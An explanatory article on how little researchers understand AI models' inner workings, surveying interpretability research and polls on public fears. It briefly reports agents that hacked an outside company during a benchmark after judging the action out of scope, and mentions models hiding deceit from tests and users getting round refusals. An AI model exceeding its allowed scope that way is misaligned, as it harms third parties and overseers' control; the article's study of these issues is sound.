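# Does it matter that nobody fully understands how AI systems work? The public fear and the arguments about it

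## What it means to say that nobody understands AI

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces more text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that make these models can describe how they built them, but admit they cannot explain in any detail how a finished model arrives at a particular answer. Many people find this alarming when they first hear of it. Others are unconcerned, since most drivers could not explain how a gearbox works either.

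Which reaction makes more sense depends largely on what "understand" means, and people who argue about AI use the word in different ways.

### Programs and models

In ordinary software, a person decides what the program should do and writes the instructions. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* notes that a video game character says a line of dialogue because somebody put it in the game, and a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that option. If a tip doesn't reach the driver, a programmer can, with patience, find the faulty instruction.

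According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the designers of a language model set up a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers don't know how to choose good values for the weights, so they start with random ones. During training, the model receives a snippet of text and guesses the next word, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Later rounds of training adjust the weights further. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) outlines one common method, in which human raters label the model's outputs by how well they match the behaviour the makers want, and training then pushes the model towards the outputs the raters preferred.

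Nobody writes a rule for summarising a financial document. The model can summarise one because training produced weights that make good summaries likely. If the summary contains a mistake, there is no faulty line of code to find, only weights, very many of which contributed to every word.

Amodei describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with him. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* of November 2024, Olah says "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". In this comparison, the designers provide a scaffold, which is the network's architecture, and a light to grow towards, which is the measure that training tries to improve, but they don't design what grows. Amodei compares the developer to a gardener who picks the species, waters it and puts up a trellis, but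 cannot predict or explain the plant's exact shape. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, still used the image in September 2026, when he told the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that developers are "sort of growing" a model.

The metaphor describes the division of labour well, since people control the conditions and training settles the details. It is less accurate about what people can see, because an engineer with access to a model can read every number in it, while no gardener can check the state of every cell in a tomato plant. Yet reading all the numbers explains little about how the model works.

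### Three senses of "understand"

The first thing a person might understand about a model is its arithmetic, and there is no mystery in it. A typical step multiplies numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the result along. The chips that do this consist of logic gates that obey simple rules. Keller and Eisenmann describe the whole passage from input to output as a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, which are the same kind of sums carried out on large tables of numbers. In this sense, Robin Hill is right to say in Communications of the ACM that "we know exactly how deep learning works".

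A second sense concerns the procedure that the arithmetic carries out. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in pictures, and that anyone with the trained network can inspect every weight and intermediate result. They reported that, even with this complete description, neither they nor anyone they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They could not explain what the numbers represent or what steps lead from the picture to the answer.

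Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, which a computer has translated from a programmer's readable text into machine instructions. Someone who wants to know what the program does must work backwards from the instructions to the method. If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty, because a model never had a readable original.

Lillicrap and Kording also suggested that the work might stay hard because some skills can't be reduced to a few rules. Tic-tac-toe can be, since it has 255,168 possible games but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, so a network that plays it well presumably contains a great deal that no short statement could capture. Everyday knowledge looks even harder to condense. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them, but nobody could derive such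 facts from a principle. If a working model must store a vast number of them, a full account of the model may be nearly as long as the model. This was a conjecture about smaller networks than today's, and interpretability researchers have since recovered some procedures from much larger ones. But it still suggests that lack of effort is not the only obstacle.

The third sense is prediction, or knowing what a model will do before it does it. This is possible without knowing the procedure the model follows. The best example in this literature comes from research that never looked inside a model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training task alone. They argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness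 ought not to matter. They then had GPT-4 count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. GPT-4 is an old model, and those percentages are not a guide to how current models perform, but the researchers had correctly predicted a rather surprising behavior from knowledge of the training objective.

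Researchers disagree about how much such forecasts can predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) observed that a model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its makers add data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) concluded that a laboratory paying for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones. Some of this apparent unpredictability came from how abilities were measured. Earlier studies had sometimes compared as few as five models across an enormous range of sizes, and a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump when it has only five points on it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*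 (2024) compared many more models and showed that several of the supposed jumps were smooth and could be predicted from the scores of weaker models.

That correction is valid, but it concerns average scores on known tests. It doesn't show how a model will respond to an unusual request that nobody thought to include. Running the model on that request would show how it responds in that one case, but there are too many possible requests to test them all.

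The claim that "nobody understands AI" is false about the arithmetic, largely true about the procedure, and partly true about prediction. Arguments on both sides go wrong when they confuse these three senses. Hill's remark does not show that developers can foresee what their models will do, nor does their inability to work out the procedure from the weights show that they can foresee nothing. For anyone worried about harm, prediction matters most. Ignorance of the procedure matters mainly because knowing how a machine works is the usual way to tell what it will do in untested conditions.

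### Who does not know

Ignorance of how a technology works can be user ignorance or collective ignorance. A driver who cannot explain a gearbox has user ignorance, because a mechanic can explain it. If the designers and mechanics could not explain it either, the ignorance would be collective. Ku and colleagues describe computer scientists as collectively ignorant in this sense, writing that "they have created systems that they do not understand".

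The difference matters because users who don't understand a product can usually assume that someone else does. In *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis (2023) suggested that people make this assumption about AI as they do about ordinary software, taking comfort in the "implicit assurance" that someone understands it and knows why it cannot go badly wrong. He conceded that he had no hard data about what the public believes. One commenter replied that ordinary software is not always transparent either, since the ranking algorithms of the large technology companies may be too complex for any one person to understand. That is fair, but people wrote those algorithms piece by piece, unlike the inner workings of an AI model, and a team can in principle divide up the job of explaining them.

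Ku and colleagues note that the training data and weights of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that made them, so outside scientists often have only the behaviour to study. This secrecy is different from collective ignorance, because a company could end it immediately by publishing its files. Scientists would then have the weights but, as in Lillicrap and Kording's example of cats and dogs, would still not understand how the system works.

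### The argument for alarm

People were complaining about this before ChatGPT. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a *Guardian* editorial from New Year's Day 2019. The newspaper argued that investigators can in theory reconstruct each small step that led to an airliner crash, but that nobody can debug a neural network that way "even in principle". Nobody has shown that this is impossible in principle, and Olah and his colleagues are trying to recover the steps a network takes.

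Amodei's essay is more careful, and it has become the standard statement of the alarm, no doubt partly because he runs one of the leading AI companies. He writes that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand their own creations. He says they are "right to be concerned", because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", though that historical claim is contestable. He claims only that developers lack understanding "at a specific or precise level", and grants that they know the general principles.

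Amodei's case for concern begins with unintended behaviour. Developers who cannot see the mechanism inside a model cannot meaningfully predict what harmful things it might do, so they struggle to rule them out. Watching the model from outside is of limited help in detecting deceit. Amodei likens it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. One may learn something from how he answers, but it would be foolish to rely on it. Deliberate misuse raises a similar problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find tricks that get round the refusals, and a trick can only be discovered when somebody stumbles on it.

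Not understanding how models work also makes their danger hard to prove. If a model did have a tendency to deceive, nobody could find it in the weights. Amodei says this leaves theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others find laughable, and he sympathizes with both groups. The lack of understanding that is supposed to be a reason for worry therefore also leaves worried people without their best evidence.

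Amodei's statement in April 2025 that no unexpected behaviour had yet risen to a major level of concern is now out of date. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, when they were supposed to be solving a benchmark. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent's written reasoning, which described the attack as "outside intended scope" but justified continuing on the grounds that the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training in response. As Amodei would have expected, nobody had ruled the behaviour out beforehand, but investigators were able to find out what had happened by reading what the agents wrote, without understanding how the models worked internally.

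It is also worth remembering that Amodei has an interest here. His company invests in interpretability and hopes, as he says openly, to gain a commercial advantage from it. That is no reason to think him wrong, but the argument had better stand up without his authority. Set out in steps, it looks like this:

1. Nobody knows how AI models produce their outputs.
2. With other technologies, somebody does know.
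3. Outside evidence, such as tests, trials and a record of use, cannot make up for the gap.
4. The possible harm is large.

Therefore, people have good reason to be concerned.

The first premise is plausible only if it is about procedure or prediction. The second explains why the news is surprising, but the argument could hold without it. Even if people had long relied on other things that nobody understood, the remaining premises might still be true of AI. A critic could then ask how people managed in those cases, and if they did so by testing carefully, the third premise would be harder to defend.

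The argument probably depends most on the third premise, which Amodei defends only in part. His terrorist example concerns a model that hides something, and it doesn't obviously apply to one that merely makes mistakes, since ordinary mistakes aren't deliberately hidden during a test. He bases the fourth premise mostly on future systems, which he thought might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027 and might match a whole country of geniuses. Because such systems would do so much on their own, he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

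Amodei responded to his concern with fairly modest proposals. He wanted more research into interpretability, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China to buy time, but he did not ask for a ban.

The most common objection is that most people drive cars without knowing how they work. *Black boxes on wheels* (2021), published by Jisc, a British body that provides digital services to universities, argues that a modern car is almost completely opaque to anyone but a specialist engineer, yet people happily trust it with their lives.

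## How much of a model's inside is understood

The argument for alarm starts from the premise that nobody knows how AI models produce their outputs. Researchers understand the design, the training and the arithmetic, so the premise must be about the procedures that the weights carry out. Interpretability researchers have been working out some of these procedures since about 2014. They disagree about how much they understand, more than ever since October 2026, when one of the field's pioneers announced that most of a model's parts are readable after all.

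### White boxes and gears

Some people deny that any understanding is missing. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argued in Communications of the ACM that a neural network is a "white box", and that it looks mysterious only because people expect to find their own concepts in it. Her example is a network that has learned to recognise dogs. A program that processes pixels has no particular reason to divide a dog up as people do, so people who look inside for the parts that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur fail to find them, and conclude that nobody knows how the network works. People may even be wrong about how they recognise dogs themselves, since someone who thinks he goes by the ears may really go by the gait or the tilt of the head. Hill points out that Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and that it would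 be astonishing to find those inside a network. She concludes that the search for meaningful parts is misguided.

This is partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, acknowledges that a concept in a model need not have a natural human description, and that researchers have mostly studied the concepts that do. They may well be missing others.

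An accurate description of a system's smallest parts can still fail to explain how the system works. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that advanced AI would kill everyone, discuss this in an online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* Their example is a car's differential, which lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds in a corner while a single shaft drives them both. If somebody asks how a differential works, a lecture on quantum fields would be accurate but unhelpful, because the person wants to hear about "the gears, not the atoms".

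Hill's description of a model as a white box that crunches numbers is like describing a car by its atoms. An explanation closer to describing the car's gears need not use everyday concepts either. Most drivers have no word for the small gears inside a differential, yet a mechanic can explain what they do and what will happen if one loses its teeth. A similar explanation of a model would cover what its parts contribute, in what order, and how the output would change if somebody altered one.

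Yudkowsky and Soares cite Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as an AI system whose builders could have said what every number in it meant. They put current understanding of AI models at less than a thousandth of that level, but admit that they did not calculate the figure.

Hill's scepticism has also proved a poor prediction. Amodei recounts that in the early years of the field, researchers studying vision models found a part that detects cars by checking whether wheel detectors are active lower down in the picture and combining that with other visual signals. A detector for a car with wheels underneath is not very different from one for a dog with a wet nose.

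### Features and superposition

The car detector was a single neuron. A neuron is a unit that does one step of the model's multiplying and adding, and its activation is the result. A neuron "fires" when its activation is high. If each neuron stood for one concept, reading a model would be tedious but straightforward. Researchers could show the model many inputs, note what makes each neuron fire, and label the neuron accordingly.

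This plan did not work for language models. Amodei writes that when Anthropic began studying them in 2021, a few neurons had clear meanings, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic. Their leading explanation, called superposition, has been that a model can use far more concepts than it has neurons. It therefore stores a concept as a combination of activations across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations.

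Astral Codex Ten's 2023 post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a small example of how two neurons can represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 means "dog", A at 1 and B at 0.5 means "apple", and three other pairs of values stand for the other three concepts. If "dog" and "heart", another of the five, come up together, their values may add up to something that looks like "apple". This works as long as concepts that share neurons rarely come up at the same time.

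On this account, the meaningful unit is a combination of neurons, which researchers call a feature, rather than a single neuron. Anthropic and other groups found they could recover features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features from a very long list. Some of these features are surprisingly subtle. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see what it does. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

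### Two answers, traced

A feature is at best one part of the mechanism that produces an answer. To explain the answer, researchers look for a circuit, a group of features or neurons that interact to carry out a step of the computation.

Amodei gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that the model reaches the answer in two steps, though it could in principle have memorized it. The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature, and a circuit for "located within" then activates a Texas feature, even though the question doesn't mention Texas. Another circuit combines Texas with "capital" and activates Austin.

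This is a real explanation because it could turn out to be wrong. If the model does reach its answer through Texas, interfering with the Texas feature should spoil the answer. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, describes this method in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*. His team finds a part that seems to do something, turns it off, and checks whether the model stops doing it. He compares the work to finding out how a mouse works, and says it is very different from analysing a program.

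The other example concerns a question that people shared online in 2024, whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Well-known models answered that it was, and when people asked them to explain, they gave further arguments for the wrong answer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Transluce, an independent research lab, found a cause of this mistake in a fairly small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each position in the model where an activation can appear, Transluce's researchers had already collected the sentences and words that made that activation strongest, and another AI had summarised each collection in English. They then asked the model the question, got the wrong answer, and looked up which activations had been strong, especially at the word "bigger". According to the summaries, several of the strongest related to the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. That would explain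 the error, since 9/11 comes after 9/9 in the calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

Transluce explained why a model made mistakes with decimals, an error people online had already found. Yudkowsky writes that he applauded hard, because he had never before seen anyone debug a model's thinking directly. He also notes that anyone could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program without months of research. The explanation is valuable, but nobody had predicted the error from the model's internals.

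### Thirty million features

The largest count of features that Amodei reports is just over 30 million, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so 30 million would be 3% at most. That percentage is rough, because the billion is itself a guess. Researchers had found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects exist. He had elsewhere put the field's overall understanding at 3%, a guess quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *No One Knows How AI Works*. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah on the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

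The percentage also depends on the 30 million features matching their labels. Researchers had begun to doubt that they did by 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. When people tried to use features for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

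Yet in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a briefing, and later the UK Parliament in a statement, that the "black box" problem had been solved. It claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without saying which advancements, and said this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the briefing.

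According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, later said that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". They also report that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, conceded under pressure that it was untrue. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement, called it "clearly incorrect", and said he did not much care about the issue. This was not a retraction, and as far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has written to either government to correct the record.

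In 2023, an OpenAI project tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model that was already old, and succeeded with 1.7% of them.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, now thinks the low figure was misleading. On 15 October 2026 he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He argues that neurons are readable units after all, and that the field, including him, misread its best evidence for superposition. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the main piece of that evidence famous.

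One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, fires at both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of unrelated concepts sharing one neuron. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, describes it that way, but adds "as far as anyone can tell". Cammarata had seen the grid of images that excite the neuron hundreds of times. When he looked again and asked what single thing it might be detecting, he saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle.

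The new reading is credible because it explains images that "cat or car" does not. The neuron also fires at V-shaped flames and fox faces, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports, and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Other outlets add the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata softened the claim slightly in a revision of 30 October, clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V is what they have in common.

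*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives a rival account of the same network. It treats the polysemantic neurons as a case of superposition and uses sparse autoencoders to separate the features mixed in them. Finding a common shape in one famous neuron does not show that sparse autoencoders were unnecessary everywhere else, though Cammarata says he found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by objects as different as cars and dogs.

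Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detected. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last would call the combination arbitrary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another case, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on apparent gibberish from web addresses. Cammarata thought this mixture was random until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words in them, and he writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

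Hill seems half right. Cammarata recommends trying to describe a neuron without using nouns for groups of things, and the everyday categories "cat" and "car" misled people for years. But once he gave those categories up, he still found something definite that he could describe in plain English.

Using modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he has done only a preliminary audit, in which he counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately, as "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised the details in a technical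 companion paper.

Some people at OpenAI considered this a historic discovery, including one who posts as Roon and thought it might come to be seen as "a major moment in scientific history". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but he also predicted in a post, reproduced in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, that ambitious interpretability "will be solved by the time we need it most". His employer, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February on the promise of this kind of work, would profit if he is right.

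### What the readable neurons leave open

The jump from 1.7% to 70% is the figure most likely to mislead, because the two numbers measure different things. OpenAI's project had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron, and the 1.7% were neurons whose explanations accounted for more than about half of the variation in their activity. The 70% were neurons with "one main meaning", which is a looser standard, and the tools have also improved. Zvi says the comparison is not like for like. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since a random sample of 500 is large enough to place the true share within about four percentage points. The gap between GPT-2 XL's 70% and Qwen's 90% doesn't show that newer models are cleaner either, because one is a share of neurons and the other is a share of poles.

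Nanda found the work interesting, but told readers it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. This objection is understandable, because if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning when a chain of small steps connects them, a long enough chain could connect almost anything. Cammarata would answer that the steps are real and that training produced them in that order. Even so, a person who knows only the label "iy" will be surprised when the neuron fires at "do it yourself", and people worry about such surprises.

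Nanda's other objection is that neurons act in combination, so researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This would be true even if every label were perfect. In Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which can form about 47 billion pairs, and even more groups of three or four. Similarly, a list naming 90% of the parts in a car's differential would not explain how the wheels can turn at different speeds.

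Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* collects evidence that models represent the days of the week as a closed loop in the space of their activations, and the years of history as a smooth curve. The position on the loop identifies the day, and no single neuron has to stand for "Tuesday", so a neuron-by-neuron list might obscure such meanings.

Still, others have found support for working with neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons can describe a model's circuits as sparsely as features from autoencoders do. Roughly, this means researchers need no more neurons than features to account for a given behaviour, so they can trace circuits without first training a second network to find the features. If the result holds up, tracing circuits will take less computation, whether or not Cammarata is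 right about superposition.

Cammarata's essay includes a demonstration similar to the Dallas example. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, and has to identify Simba, the hero, first. With 18 neurons removed, the model answers "Simba" instead, as if it had stopped at the intermediate step. With 18 random neurons removed from the same layers, it still gives "Scar" a probability of 91%.

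Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on three much smaller models in November. He wrote questions that chained two facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. For each chain, he overwrote the activations of 12 chosen neurons with values recorded while the model answered only the first half of the question. In 28 of 32 chains, this made the halfway answer (France) more likely than the final one (Paris). Overwriting 12 random neurons never had that effect. This part of his results agrees with Goodfire's demonstration.

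He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough. For the *Lion King* chain, four sufficed in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the effect alone. So a researcher may correctly report that one set of neurons produces an effect, even though a different set would also produce it. The groups also had much weaker effects on other chains, which suggests that explaining one answer does not explain the next.

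Another of Yavuz's experiments also gives reason for caution about the 9.11 diagnosis. He had a small model answer questions about capital cities and silenced 12 selected neurons. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while silencing random neurons had no effect. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. They had been supplying a nearly constant signal whatever the city was, not knowledge about a particular capital. A change in the answer after suppression is therefore weak evidence about what the suppressed parts mean. Transluce has stronger evidence for its diagnosis, because it wrote its labels before anyone asked about 9.11 and the labels made sense of the particular mistake.

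These results come from one researcher, Yavuz, working on small models. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute its findings. He notes that the public write-up doesn't report how Goodfire chose the number of neurons or how it removed them. The companion paper may explain both.

A larger disagreement is about what happens as models grow. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability can catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is much more complex than the last. Cammarata thinks that size helps. Larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each neuron researchers identify limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. He suspects that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching unlabelled neurons for a vague concept such as deception. His audit of Qwen3-32B is some evidence for this, but researchers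 have no known answers to check their labels against. In the largest models, even a small unidentified share is a lot of neurons, since 3% of a million is 30,000.

### What "nobody understands" can accurately claim

The claim that nobody fully understands AI systems is false if it means that researchers find only noise inside a model. They can explain how one model identified Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and why another made a mistake when comparing 9.11 with another number. They can also plausibly label a large share of the neurons in at least some models. An expert who told the public in 2026 that a model's numbers are indecipherable would be out of date.

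In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, called it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", and Nanda agreed. A narrower claim is still true. Nobody can explain how a large model as a whole produces its outputs, or predict with confidence from its internals what it will do in an untested situation. Cammarata's essay is consistent with this. He calls the idea that readable neurons might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative", and even with every neuron labeled, researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do together.

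## What the public believes and what it fears

In *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, posted in December 2023, Thane Ruthenis suspected that most people had not heard of the gaps in researchers' understanding of AI, and predicted that they would worry a good deal more if they knew. Polls since then give some support to his claim about what people believe, but his prediction about worry is much harder to test.

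### Programmed, looked up or magic

Ruthenis meant that people assume somebody programmed ChatGPT and understands it, without having reasoned their way to that view. In his account, they know that AI is a kind of software and little else about it, so they suppose that people wrote it. He based this partly on forums unrelated to technology, where people write that a chatbot has "been programmed to" do something, and partly on his memory of how little he knew about AI before he took an interest in it.

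Some commenters who explain AI to outsiders had noticed the same thing. Others thought the public has a far less detailed picture than Ruthenis assumed. One commenter's relative, who edits photographs for a living, often meets customers who have no idea what a file is, even when they have already emailed her one. The commenter wrote that such people see a computer or a microwave as a "magic black box" and go to "a more powerful wizard" if it breaks. Another commenter predicted that such people would hardly react to hearing that AI is a black box, since anything to do with a computer is a black box to them.

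The objection is probably right about how little many users know, but its wizard example, if anything, supports Ruthenis. Someone who takes a broken computer to a wizard doesn't understand it himself but assumes that somebody does. He can find it unsettling that nobody fully understands AI even if he doesn't know what a file is.

The best data comes from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research. They wrote mostly about attitudes to AI but published the whole dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the answers about how chatbots work. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% of respondents chose the most accurate answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, which is close to the belief Ruthenis described,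 and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

The pollsters also asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a question. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The most popular answer, with 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly.

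Ruthenis seems to have been right that most people imagine a machine somebody could explain. Sixty-six percent think a chatbot uses a database or a script, either of which an engineer could easily explain. And 56% think it writes using something people deliberately put into it, either rules written by programmers or answers people typed in. Only a third think programmers wrote the rules, so Ruthenis was wrong if he meant that most people believe this.

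It is less clear how firmly they believe it. With four possible answers, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and 28% is barely better. But random guessing would not have made the database answer so popular. Mishra suspects that people think of chatbots as something like search engines. The database answer may also have just sounded the most sensible to people who had never thought about the question. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India by CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, offers some support for this. Its interviewees lacked a clear vocabulary for what chatbots do, and instead used words for human activities, such as "thinking" and "reading".

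Neither of Searchlight's questions was about who understands AI. Engineers can't explain every answer a model gives, but someone can know that the model learned from text and still assume that they can. The 39% who answered correctly might be as surprised as anyone else to learn otherwise.

### What people say they are worried about

Americans are worried about AI. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, regularly asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the answers of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The share who were more concerned was 52%, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally.

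*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

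Results like these depend a good deal on who conducts the survey and who answers it. In March 2026, Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, in which 40% of respondents were excited, 23% concerned, and 35% both. That is nearly the reverse of Pew's result. Almost two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, whereas about half of Pew's never used a chatbot. The surveys asked about use differently, but Fathom may well have reached people who were keener on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found more concern than excitement, as Pew did, so Pew's result is probably closer to the truth.

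People can worry about AI without worrying that nobody understands it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 57% of whom rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. When these respondents explained why in their own words, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. According to New Space Economy, a website that summarised the results, 18% mentioned misinformation and 17% mentioned a loss of human control.

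Loss of control comes closest to the alarm that Ruthenis had in mind, and about a tenth of all adults (17% of 57%) gave it as their main reason. Even in this group, some people presumably fear machines that nobody understands, while others may fear machines that work exactly as their owners intend. Pew asked only for the main reason, so some respondents may have had others that they didn't write down.

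In 2025, Pew also asked how important it is for people to understand what AI is, and 73% called it important, according to New Space Economy. Courses and clear articles could largely satisfy this wish for the public to know more about AI, but they could not supply an explanation that the developers don't have themselves.

None of these pollsters asked whether people know that developers cannot fully explain their models, or whether this worries them, so the surveys don't show how much of Pew's 52% comes from that worry. A pollster could measure how this fact affects concern by telling it to a randomly chosen half of the respondents, then asking everyone the same question about how concerned they are.

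### Dread and the unknown

Older research on other hazards gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised it in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power, bicycles and food colouring, on characteristics including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether those exposed know about it, and whether scientists do. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so two underlying factors could account for most of the differences between hazards.

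Slovic called one factor "dread risk". A hazard scores high on it if people feel that they cannot control the hazard, that it could cause a catastrophe, that its effects are fatal, or that some people bear the danger while others get the benefit. He called the other factor "unknown risk". It covers hazards that are new, cannot be observed directly, cause harm only after a delay, or are poorly understood by the people exposed and by scientists. A technology that its makers cannot explain seems to belong near the top of the scale for unknown risk.

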